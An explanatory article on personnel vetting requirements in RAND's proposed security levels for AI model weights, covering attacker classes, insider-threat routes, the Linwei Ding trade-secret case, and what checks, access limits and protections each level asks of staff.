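# Personnel security requirements in proposed security levels for AI model weights

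## What are security levels for model weights, and what is personnel vetting?

Personnel security covers whom an organisation hires, what it lets them access, and how it notices when one of them becomes a risk. Governments have long applied it to staff who handle state secrets. Since 2024, several groups have proposed similar measures for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, with stricter demands on staff as the expected attacker grows stronger. The best-known proposals are *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, set out five security levels, and the SL5 Standard, a 2026 draft from the SL5 Task Force on how to reach the highest level.

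### Model weights and their value to a thief

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts its training data well, and together they encode what the model can do. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes of storage.

Weights are expensive to make and cheap to use, which makes them attractive to thieves. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words, at 2024 prices. Someone who copies the weights avoids the cost of training, data collection and research. The thief still needs computers to run the model and a description of its architecture (the structure the weights fit into), but it may be possible to infer the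 architecture from the weights.

The developer also cannot supervise a stolen copy. A company that sells access over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted that people who run openly released models on their own machines need not share data with the developer, which limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse. The same is true of a stolen model, and the developer cannot recall it. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. The developers were Meta and the French company Mistral.

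Weights are easier to guard than most of an AI company's knowledge. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture but not terabytes of weights. Most staff who work with a model can do so through an interface without reading the weights, so a company can, in principle, keep the number of people with direct access small.

### Five classes of attacker, five levels of protection

For their RAND study, Sella Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 people: national security officials, security specialists, staff at AI companies and independent AI experts, along with two specialists in insider threats. They graded attacks by "operational capacity" (OC), a rough measure of the people, time, money and infrastructure behind a single operation. They defined each security level (SL) by the attacker class with the same number.

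| Attacker class | Effort behind one operation, at most | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | SL1 likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 likely stops most untargeted or moderate-effort attacks |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far less money but real access | SL3 likely stops syndicates or insiders |
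| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level groups | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 likely stops most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, plus state resources | SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

The top class, OC5, has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of the class below. Its 1,000 specialists have skills years ahead of anything public, and their fields include human intelligence gathering and physical operations as well as hacking. They have legal cover, access that a state has built up over decades, and the ability to intercept communications infrastructure. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, also at RAND, reprint these definitions unchanged in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) and apply the same five classes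 to the theft of research ideas.

These classes grade operations, so the same attacker can appear in more than one. A low-priority job by a capable hacker group counts as OC2. A leading cyber power can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A company choosing a security level therefore has to estimate how badly a state would want its particular model.

To turn the classes into levels, the team listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories and asked experts to rate how feasible each method was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5. The scheme generally introduced a defence against a method at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for it. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but less on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.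 The definitions reflect this disagreement, describing the first four levels as "likely" to work and SL5 as one that "could plausibly" be claimed to succeed. In 2024 RAND also judged SL5 out of reach and described the levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

### Insider threat

The third class combines insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher, with criminal hacking groups. The two have little in common, but the RAND team put them together because a robust defence against either costs about as much. Each class includes the capacities of those below it, so a company that aims for SL4 or SL5 also has to defend against insiders. The threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, although the team called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

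An insider is someone who has inside knowledge of an organisation or to whom it has given access. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines insider threat as the potential for an insider to use that access or knowledge to harm the organisation. A former employee with no working password can still be an insider, because knowledge alone is enough.

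CISA's definition of insider threat also covers complacent and unintentional acts, not only malicious ones. An engineer who sells a copy of the weights acts maliciously. One who moves a copy to a less secure server because the approved route is slow is complacent, and one who types a password into a forged login page causes harm unintentionally. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a US membership association, includes unintentional insiders who cause harm, or substantially raise the chance of serious harm later, by doing nothing. Its examples of unintentional harm include phishing, lost records and accidental publication. CISA revised its guidance for employers in 2026, adding material on AI, remote work and involuntary departures. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the guidance still covers malicious, negligent and accidental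 conduct.

The RAND classes focus on a narrower kind of insider. OC3 includes "attempts" by insiders, such as a senior member of the research team, and the word "attempts" implies intent. Employees who are tricked appear mainly as a route for outsiders, under headings such as social engineering. This difference matters because vetting reveals more about a person's honesty and loyalties than about whether they will click on a malicious link.

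### From a background check to a clearance

Personnel vetting means assessing whether to trust a person with access. It happens before they get access and, in stricter systems, continues for as long as they have it.

An ordinary employer's background check is the lightest form of personnel vetting. The company, often through a commercial screening firm, confirms the applicant's identity, searches criminal records, and contacts former employers or other references. It may also verify degrees or, for jobs that involve money, get a credit report. The company decides how thorough the check is and how to judge the results, and it usually runs the check once, at hiring.

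The US government vets people who work for it or on its behalf, in some cases through a public trust investigation. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, an applicants' guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes public trust positions as jobs that involve no classified information but in which misconduct or poor judgment could harm government operations or public confidence. The agency first rates how much damage someone in the job could do, and that rating determines the depth of the investigation. According to *Personnel Vetting Basics*, a government fact sheet, the decision depends on whether the person obeys the law, follows workplace rules and shows loyalty to the United States. Company checks have no real equivalent of the loyalty test.

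A security clearance is a government decision that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a certain level. The levels are based on how much harm disclosure could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is a designation that gives Top Secret holders access to particular bodies of material, not a fourth level. The combination is abbreviated TS/SCI.

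People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. A government agency, or a contractor that already has government approval, must first sponsor them for a job that requires one, normally after a conditional offer of employment.

The applicant then fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), the government's long questionnaire for national security positions. It covers places lived, past jobs, foreign travel, close associates and other topics, and an omission or false answer can lead to denial. Applicants now complete the form in an online government system called eApp, as the job site ClearedJobs.Net explains in *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*. The agency runs initial checks on identity, citizenship, credit, and federal financial and law enforcement records. Some agencies grant an interim clearance based on these checks while the rest of the investigation continues.

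An investigator then compares the applicant's answers with records, and may interview the applicant, the references and others who know the applicant well. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts more than 95 percent of federal background investigations. The investigator gathers the facts but does not decide the case.

A trained government official who was not part of the investigation makes that decision, called adjudication, by applying a common set of national guidelines to the whole file. Walsh and colleagues point out that agencies still weigh risk according to their own missions, so one may accept an issue that another would not. Some agencies also require a polygraph or a medical or psychological examination. A rejected applicant may have a right to appeal.

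People who receive a favourable decision then undergo continuous vetting. Until recently, the government reinvestigated clearance holders only every five to ten years, which left long gaps. Automated checks now continuously search data on terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit and public records, along with agency-specific information. Clearance holders also update their questionnaire every five years, and they must report certain changes in their lives and worrying behaviour by others.

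A person with a clearance can see classified information only if the sponsoring agency also grants access and the person needs that specific information for their work. Some people are eligible for years without seeing anything classified.

Public trust and a clearance differ in the decision that follows the investigation and what that decision permits. The investigations themselves are often similar in depth. Under a reform that will take several years to complete, the government is reducing five tiers of investigation to three, and a high-risk public trust job will fall in the same tier as a Top Secret one.

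### What a private employer can order

Of these, a private employer can order only the ordinary background check on its own authority. It can make that check much more thorough by adding a long questionnaire, interviews and yearly repeat checks. But the company still reaches its own conclusion, and with few exceptions it cannot search the federal records used in government vetting.

The agency whose work a person will do is responsible for their public trust investigation. The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Office of Personnel Management, allow agencies to request investigations only from authorised providers. The system covers private-sector staff only when the executive branch subjects them to it.

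The government must approve a company before it considers the company's employees for security clearances. According to DCSA, a company cannot apply for its own approval, known as a facility clearance. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and DCSA's *Submitting a Sponsorship Request* requires that the company have a legitimate need to see classified information to perform a classified contract. Once approved, the company can sponsor its own employees, but the government still decides whether to clear each one.

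Under eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020), the federal rule for contractors, information is classified only if the government has determined that it needs protection for national security and has designated it as classified. Weights that a company trains for its own business, and that no agency has classified, do not qualify, even if they might be dangerous if stolen. Some of the company's staff may hold clearances because it also does classified work, but the clearances are justified by that work and not by access to the weights.

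Hiring people who already hold clearances does not fully solve this problem. Federal standards require agencies to end a person's continuous vetting when that person stops working for or on behalf of the government. If a former intelligence officer joins an AI company that does no government work, the government therefore no longer vets them, even if their past investigation was thorough.

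## Why do the authors expect state attackers to work through employees?

Intelligence services hack, but they also employ people who specialize in recruiting others, and the definitions of OC4 and OC5 both list human intelligence gathering among the skills available. RAND adds that different kinds of attack often work as separate paths to the weights. A company that hardens its software but leaves its staff exposed therefore leaves open a path that states have long used. How much this matters depends on how easily states can use that path.

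### Five routes through people

The RAND team uses "human intelligence" for attacks that work by influencing people instead of technical systems, and it lists five.

*Bribes and cooperation* covers paying or persuading someone to act for the attacker. The motive isn't always money. RAND gives the example of Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence for well over a decade and was recruited because she opposed US policy in Central America. Robert Hanssen, who spied from inside the FBI, claimed he did it purely for money, though people who knew him suspected other motives too.

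*Extortion* uses a threat instead of a reward. The threat may be legal, financial or physical, and may target the employee's family or friends. The team cites an accusation that Russia threatened to kill the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers unless they spied for it.

*Candidate placement* means getting an agent hired. The state employs and trains the agent before they apply, which takes time and money. But many organisations look for similar qualifications, so a state can send an agent it trained years ago to a company it has only just become interested in. Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of Israel's Institute of Biological Research, passed weapons research to the Soviet Union. US authorities accused Hanjuan Jin, a software engineer at Motorola, of sending confidential material to China.

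In *organisational leverage*, an investor, donor or business partner acquires a financial or legal hold over the company as a whole and uses it to obtain access, perhaps without the company realising. In *organisationally approved access*, some or all of the executives knowingly agree to let an outsider in, often in secret. The team also cautions that companies in countries whose intelligence services operate forcefully at home will find their weights much harder to protect than its analysis implies.

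### Why recruitment is easier than it looks

A foreign officer should find it difficult to recruit an engineer by simply asking them to betray their employer, which is how people with no experience of espionage tend to picture it. Many employees are loyal and would refuse, and an employee who refused could report the approach and expose the state behind it.

RAND replies that a recruiter does not have to reveal who is asking or why. Approaches often begin as ordinary professional contact with an attractive business or academic offer, and the recruiter can pose as almost anyone. The recruiter can also fit the story to the employee, for example by appealing to transparency with someone who thinks the company should be more open, or by describing a plan to slow AI down to someone who thinks it is advancing too fast. An employee who reports the approach will then name the wrong party.

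An employee can help a foreign state without intending to. Some will not think they are doing anything wrong, because the request looks like legitimate paid work.

This shows that approaching an employee is cheap and fairly safe for the attacker, but not how often employees cooperate, so the team relied on expert estimates of that rate.

### From feasibility scores to requirements

The table gives the team's feasibility scores for the five routes. Its last column applies the rule for assigning defences to levels.

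| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Level at which a defence enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Organisational leverage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Organisationally approved access | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | SL3 |

Each RAND score represents the chance that a single operation succeeds. A 1 means up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60 percent, 4 means 60 to 80 percent, and 5 means more than 80 percent. An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. RAND assumes the target is an average technology company with only the basic protections of SL1. OC3 includes different kinds of attackers, so its score for each attack is that of the member best at it.

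All five routes score 5 for the most capable states. Running unauthorised code is the only one of the other eight categories that also scores 5. Some technical attacks look much harder even for these states. Breaking the physical protection of secure hardware and reading secrets from a machine's stray emissions both score 3. If those estimates are roughly right, a state has good reason to try working through the staff of a technically strong company.

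The team counts social engineering, such as fooling someone into giving up a password, under stolen credentials rather than human intelligence. Social engineering scores 3 for amateurs and 5 for every class of attacker from OC3 upwards. An ordinary state operation (OC4) is therefore more likely to succeed by deceiving an employee than by bribing one.

The rule's threshold is a score above 1, which means a better than one-in-five chance. Bribery, extortion and approved access pass that threshold at OC3, so defences against them belong at SL3. Placement and leverage pass it at OC4. The published levels fit this pattern fairly well. SL3 introduces an insider threat program, and SL4 adds a more advanced one and vetting of investors. No human intelligence route first passes the threshold at OC5, so the rule cannot explain why the requirements keep rising at SL5. Those additions come from the other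 part of the method, in which the team revised each level through rounds of expert comment to account for layered defences and interactions between measures.

The cut-off also hides the effect of repeated attempts, as RAND acknowledges. A method with a 10 percent chance of success scores 1, yet ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 65 percent of the time. The extortion scores look odd too, because the two weakest classes of attacker get a 1 even though RAND notes in the accompanying text that even minor criminals can find out where someone lives and threaten them. The scores take account of whether an attacker would be willing to go ahead, which may explain why these are so low.

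A more serious limitation is that the scores apply to an imagined company with almost no defences. They support having some protection against recruitment, but they can't be used to estimate how far any particular protection, including vetting, would lower the odds.

### How firm the estimates are

The scores come from a small number of people. RAND's methods chapter lists 32 interviewees (the study's conclusion gives 31), including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six national security officials who specialise in information security. Only two interviewees specialised in insider threats, although some of the officials may well have known about the subject from their work.

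The team first asked experts for estimates, then showed them draft scores and invited corrections, and finally held workshops where they could argue with one another. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the 38 methods, and the team encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. An unchallenged score may therefore mean that experts agreed with it, or only that nobody commented on it. The final scores are a rounded judgement of where opinion centred, not a calculated average. The team discarded opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something it had already done.

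The experts' opinions on human intelligence varied widely. They agreed fairly closely on digital attacks but much less on supply chains, physical break-ins, wiretapping and recruitment. They also agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about the weaker classes. Both kinds of disagreement affect the table's OC4 and OC5 columns, which the argument about states depends on.

Yet the experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and that companies should make a serious effort to reduce it. Someone can be sure that recruitment is a danger without being sure whether a state would succeed 50% or 90% of the time.

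Many of the national security experts told the team that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, a count of public cases would understate the threat, but outsiders cannot check the experts' higher estimates. *AI Integrity* (2026), a separate threat assessment, offers loose support. It covers tampering with AI systems, not theft, but it ranks states as the most likely attackers and insiders as "moderately likely", and notes that the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits staff.

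### Cases in the technology sector

Most of the spies in the RAND examples worked for governments. The best-documented case from an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Prosecutors' counts ranged from more than 500 files to more than 1,000. The files contained trade secrets about the chips, networking equipment and software Google uses to train and run large models. The accounts of the case do not mention model weights.

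According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company around June 2022, and the offer came several months after the copying began. In 2023 he founded his own company in China to build systems for training large models. Prosecutors said that he didn't tell Google about either connection, and that an intern used his identification card several times while he was in China to make it look as if he was in the office.

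In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Ding did not apply to a Chinese government talent program until late 2023.

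The trade secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. The US government has continued to treat the case as a matter between states. In October it sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

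The case is good evidence that a trusted engineer can copy valuable material from a leading AI company for months. It is weaker evidence that states work through employees. Nothing in these accounts shows that an intelligence service recruited Ding, he seems to have started copying before he had the job offer, and the court did not accept that he was working for a government. He fits the disgruntled or ambitious insider of OC3 better than the recruited agent of OC4 or OC5.

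People who argue for stricter security have sometimes drawn more from the Ding case than that. In *Security*, a talk she gave as co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, Thiergart (2025) described a Chinese engineer walking out of Google with over 500 documents on "classified chip design". The designs were company secrets that no government had classified. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) said that Ding stole the secrets "for the benefit of China", which fits the January verdict better than the part of it that still stands.

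Gekker and colleagues also describe a case in which a state's role is much clearer than in the Google case. North Korean operatives have obtained IT jobs at US companies by using stolen identities and AI-generated images. Some have run "laptop farms", places in the US where company laptops stay switched on so that a worker abroad appears to be logging in locally. This is a simpler form of the candidate placement that the RAND team described, because the state needs a convincing false identity instead of an agent with a carefully prepared career. The case shows that a state's workers can get past ordinary checks when hiring is remote. However, Gekker and colleagues do not name an AI developer among the employers, and the jobs they describe are general IT positions, not posts with access to model weights.

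Neither case is a confirmed example of a state recruiting or planting someone to steal a frontier model, which is what the RAND team fears most. Much of this activity stays secret, so the absence of a public case is weak evidence that it has not happened.

### Stricter vetting, or stricter limits on access?

The argument about disguised recruiters is a reason to worry about employees, but it is a weaker reason to vet them. If a recruiter can win over an honest person with a false story, that person may have had nothing to hide when the company checked them, so even an accurate check might not have prevented the theft.

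Vetting is most clearly useful against candidate placement, where the person arrives with a hidden loyalty and perhaps a false identity. It could help somewhat against bribery and extortion by revealing debts, or family members whom a foreign state could threaten, but most people with these vulnerabilities will never betray anyone. Checks on employees do nothing about an investor's leverage or executives who have agreed to grant access.

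RAND's priorities at SL3, the level where the threat model first includes insiders, are mostly about access. The team stresses reducing the number of people authorised to reach the weights, building interfaces that let staff use a model without being able to copy it, and keeping several independent layers of defence. Unlike vetting, these measures also work against an outsider who has stolen an employee's password or taken over a laptop, because the account the outsider controls can do less.

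The risk of insider theft depends heavily on how many people can reach the weights. If 1,000 people have access, and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of helping a thief in a given year, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99 percent. Vetting that halved each person's risk would lower the total only to about 92 percent. Limiting access to 20 people, without vetting, would lower it to about 10 percent, and doing both would lower it to about 5 percent. These inputs are invented, and a real state would concentrate its efforts on the 20 people with access. Each of them would then be a more valuable target, which is a reason to scrutinize them closely.

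Some of the RAND interviewees insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company sharply cuts the number of people authorised to access them, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The RAND team argues that better interfaces ease this conflict, because they let researchers keep working with a model without being able to copy it.

Gekker and colleagues argue that AI companies should have something closer to government vetting, because commercial screening cannot detect financial vulnerability to blackmail, troubling contacts with foreign intelligence services or susceptibility to coercion. The industry, government and civil society leaders they consulted ranked enhanced background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness but did not include them among the ten most important priorities. Those priorities did include two technical ways of protecting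 weights: specialised tamper-resistant hardware, and confidential computing, which shields data while a machine is processing it.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts thorough vetting, strong deterrents and a low number of flagged staff as evidence that a developer has insider risk under control. But it also says that "even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate this risk" and that foreign agents are hard to catch. Its source for this is a news article, so the claim is closer to a common view among specialists than to a finding.

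Vetting also produces files that a foreign intelligence recruiter would want. RAND's examples include the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which China-based attackers used a subcontractor's stolen credential and affected tens of millions of SF-86 background-check records. A company that collects similar answers from its own staff has to protect them.

How much weight a company should give vetting depends on what it is trying to protect. Limits on access suit model weights, which no one can memorise, much better than they suit research ideas. Thiergart points out that an important algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code. The designs and software for training systems that Ding took belong with the ideas. For weights, the RAND argument supports strict limits on access first, with close vetting of the few people who keep access and of those who run the controls.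 For secrets that many employees must carry in their heads, a company cannot restrict access nearly as much, so vetting matters more.

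## What does RAND's framework ask of staff at each level?

RAND's first two security levels, SL1 and SL2, call for staff to learn good security habits. Staff vetting begins at SL3. SL4 and SL5 add closer supervision, help defending against foreign intelligence services, and physical protection for people who might be threatened. No level calls for a security clearance.

RAND lists each level's measures as short labels in an overview table and explains them in an appendix. The labels give little detail about the requirements for staff. For example, the overview lists an "insider threat program" at SL3, but only the appendix says that this includes background checks. Each level keeps every measure from the levels below it, so the table here combines the two versions and shows only what each level adds. It includes some measures that RAND filed under physical security or general policy but that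 apply directly to people.

| Level | New training and reporting | New checks, supervision and protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Basic security training for new employees | None |
| SL2 | Regular mandatory training for everyone; training on configuration errors for staff whose work affects the weights | Monitoring software on devices that join the network; practice phishing attacks |
| SL3 | Training on how to recognise a recruiter's approach; a way to report risks to leadership; notice that the company monitors work with the weights | Background checks for all employees; extensive screening every six months for people with sensitive access |
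| SL4 | Instructions for reporting illegitimate access, including to outside authorities | Two-tier insider threat program; occasional integrity testing; vetting of investors and others with influence |
| SL5 | None | No one works alone with the system that holds the weights; physical protection and counterintelligence support for senior staff and people who handle sensitive material |

### Training and drills at SL1 and SL2

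At SL1, new employees learn about passwords, remote work and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The company trusts staff to keep sensitive information on company devices. It gives only the relevant groups access to the weights and logs which account opened them and when, but SL1 does not require it to vet the people who use those accounts.

SL2 requires staff to take regular training on social engineering, handling credentials, untrusted USB devices and reporting suspicious activity. Employees who manage storage or keep systems running also learn which configuration mistakes could expose the weights. The security team then tests its colleagues with phishing messages and other tricks an opportunistic attacker might use. People who fall for them get more training.

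These drills show who is careless. A dishonest employee who knows the rules would pass them easily.

At SL2, a device must have monitoring software installed before it can connect to the company's network. RAND's example of this software is a type of digital certificate that companies commonly install to inspect traffic on their own networks. The company also keeps an uneditable record of sensitive actions, which could help it reconstruct a theft.

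At SL2, RAND still allows access for "the full relevant development team" without background checks, because that level's threat model excludes insiders.

### The first checks on people at SL3

SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders, and the first to include background checks and repeat checks. The company checks all employees. Those with access to the weights or to "any sensitive systems" also go through "extensive screening" every six months.

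RAND does not say what either check should cover, who should carry it out or what result should end someone's access. The interval is much shorter than the government's old reinvestigation cycle for clearance holders. But a company could satisfy the wording either by repeating a criminal records search twice a year or by building something much closer to the government's continuous vetting.

The size of the group is also unclear. At SL2, the team's notion of sensitive access includes direct access to the weights, access to code that can reach them, and access to configuration files that affect security. If "sensitive systems" is equally broad, the six-monthly screening would cover many engineers who could not copy the weights themselves.

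The rest of the insider threat program relies on employees noticing suspicious behaviour and on their fear of being caught. Staff learn what to look for and how to report it. In support, RAND cites a US Defense Department study of cases from 1985 to 2017. In almost 40 percent of the cases in which an employee was convicted of taking information, people had noticed worrying behaviour or a change in behaviour before the arrest. That is a good reason to make reporting easy, but the study recorded no such warning in most of these cases. It also doesn't show how often colleagues notice similar behaviour in people who never steal anything.

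As a deterrent, the company tells employees that it monitors work with the weights and that a breach would have severe consequences. It may warn them that it will aggressively prosecute anyone who tampers with sensitive files, whether on purpose or through negligence. RAND says that having employees sign such a statement appears to improve awareness and compliance.

SL3 also includes training employees to recognize disguised attempts to recruit them. The security team should preferably stage attacks to see whether employees report them. Any employee can raise a security risk with leadership, which must have it investigated.

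For overall program design, RAND refers companies to CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* and a framework from the National Insider Threat Task Force, a US government body. A company that followed these guides closely would have a fuller program than the short list in the appendix describes.

### Limits on what trusted staff can do

SL3 also limits how many people can have access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. No one has permanent access, and at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code. SL4 and SL5 tighten the conditions of access but do not lower these limits.

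The limit on data output can reduce the need to trust any one person. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher gets 1 GB of output a month, and there are at most 50 accounts. At that rate, one bribed researcher would need more than 80 years to take a 1 TB model. RAND advises planning as if the useful part of the weights were at least ten times smaller, because compressed or partial copies may still work well. That shortens the theft to about eight years, by which time the model would probably be long out of date.

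An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need only two months. RAND's other example, a ceiling of 1 percent of the weights per year for everyone combined, would prevent this, but 50 researchers would have to share about 10 GB a year. The looser rule protects well against a single insider but much less well against a group or an outsider who has taken over many accounts. Monitoring therefore still matters, and SL3 calls for automatic alerts and manual checks of sensitive activity.

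Two other SL3 measures test whether the limits work. The company gives employee credentials to an outside team of expert hackers and asks them to act like a rogue insider. It also places "honeypots", such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alarm when anyone opens it, and hides their locations from most employees. Many of the experts RAND consulted thought honeypots were ineffective.

In 2024, RAND named insider threat programs as an urgent priority that frontier AI companies had not yet fully implemented. It thought most of its urgent priorities were feasible within about a year. Thiergart has since estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Companies do not publish their levels, so this is a personal estimate. It is also weak evidence about background checks, because many ordinary employers run them and a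 company may do so long before it meets the rest of SL3.

### Two tiers of staff at SL4

SL4 splits the insider threat program into two tiers.

The broad tier covers everyone with access to internal resources such as the company network or codebase, which at a software company means most employees. For them, the program should at least match the US National Insider Threat Policy, issued by the White House in 2011. The government requires such programs where people handle classified data, and RAND recommends them for sensitive unclassified information.

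The narrow tier covers people with direct access to the weights. RAND bases its proposal for them on the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US Defense Department uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. RAND mentions only two features that the company's version would include: some monitoring of employees and, "if possible", support from counterintelligence agencies, which detect and stop foreign spies.

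RAND says the company's version should be "commensurate" with the nuclear one, but companies could interpret that word differently. One might decide that monitoring and a contact at the FBI are enough. Another might copy the Defense Department manual's rules on who qualifies for the work and who must leave it. The nuclear reference is the closest the framework comes to asking for clearance-like vetting of staff, but RAND doesn't specify any such vetting.

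SL4 also adds occasional integrity testing. In security work this usually means staging a situation, such as giving an employee a chance to break a rule, but employers also use the term for questionnaires meant to predict dishonesty. RAND does not say which it means. It includes the measure because at least some tests have been shown to deter misconduct, though it says no one knows how well the various tests predict behaviour. On that reasoning, the tests are useful mainly because employees know they happen, and passing one is weak evidence of loyalty.

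At SL3, employees report risks to leadership, which doesn't help if the leaders have agreed to let an outsider in. At SL4, the company states that third parties may never have access to the weights, and it tells employees how to report suspected violations outside the company, for example to the FBI if a senior official is involved. RAND already scores this kind of approved access as achievable by OC3 attackers, so it introduces the outside channel one level later than its own rule would suggest.

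In RAND's overview, the only label that uses the word "vetting" covers investors and "other positions of influence". The company vets them thoroughly so that no one can use the organisational leverage described earlier to weaken its security. RAND suggests deciding which roles and relationships to examine by borrowing from DCSA's guidelines on foreign ownership, control or influence, which the agency developed for a different purpose.

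Several SL4 rules also affect daily work. Employees may not bring phones near the protected network without an exception, and guests may not bring them at all. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours, to give more people a chance to spot a malicious one. Even two people together need further approval to enter the area where the weights are kept. Some monitoring systems stay hidden from most employees. The security team grows to about 100 people, and at least ten need hands-on experience with the kind of attacks that capable states carry out.

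### Supervision and protection at SL5

SL5 adds no deeper background checks, even though RAND gave the most capable states its top score on every human intelligence route. SL5's new measures restrict what trusted people can do and protect them from pressure.

No one, including authorised staff, may interact with the system that holds the weights unless another trusted person is present. This rule, called two-person integrity, prevents even an agent who has passed every check from working unobserved. It fails if both people are working for the attacker, or if the observer doesn't understand what the other person is doing. If the weights are on a completely isolated network, several people must also review and approve any information that leaves it, and no more than 50 GB may leave in a month.

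SL5 also provides personal protection to senior officials and to everyone who handles sensitive material. RAND lists physical protection such as security guards, counterintelligence support and other ways to make these people harder to threaten or extort. The aim is to stop attackers from forcing loyal employees to cooperate, which vetting alone cannot do. RAND does not say whether the protection extends to employees' families, although its example of extortion involved threats to families.

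Another SL5 proposal would rely less on the loyalty of most staff. The weights would be stored in specialised tamper-resistant hardware that can run and adjust the model but cannot output the weights. No person or group could then access the weights except through a few fixed operations. RAND considers this far more robust than its other approaches, but in 2024 it knew of no such device.

### Why the summary "from background checks to clearances" is half right

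RAND's framework introduces background checks at SL3 but does not progress from them to clearances. Its table of SL1 and SL2 measures includes no background checks.

No level of RAND's framework requires a government clearance or a private equivalent, and none mentions interviews with the employee or their references, an SF-86-style questionnaire or a polygraph. The closest the framework comes is the six-monthly screening at SL3 and the nuclear program that RAND offers as a model at SL4.

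At SL5, RAND's framework asks for protection equivalent to that required for TS/SCI. It lists this under weight security, not personnel security, and the appendix applies it to any system that contains or can access the weights. The document the appendix cites gives technical specifications for building and managing the secure rooms where people work with SCI. RAND also says that the company does not need government accreditation. Readers may mistake the entry for a demand for Top Secret clearances because TS/SCI is best known as something a person holds.

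RAND doesn't say that equivalent protection must include equivalent vetting of staff. That is a reasonable view of what good protection would take, since the government lets only cleared and approved staff into those rooms. RAND does advise companies to consult government bodies for the full specifications, which may contain more than building rules.

Later documents refer explicitly to clearances. The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes its staff tiers as the strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearance programs and includes verified interviews with employees and their references at the top two tiers. Gekker and colleagues likewise call for "clearance-like systems" inside AI companies, outside the federal classified programs. Both go beyond what RAND asked for in 2024, so RAND's framework is the wrong source to cite for clearing AI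 company staff.

### How much weight the benchmarks can bear

RAND calls the list of measures at each level a benchmark. It estimates that each list is the minimum a system needs to meet the level's goal, but says the lists are for information only and should not override the judgement of a company's security team.

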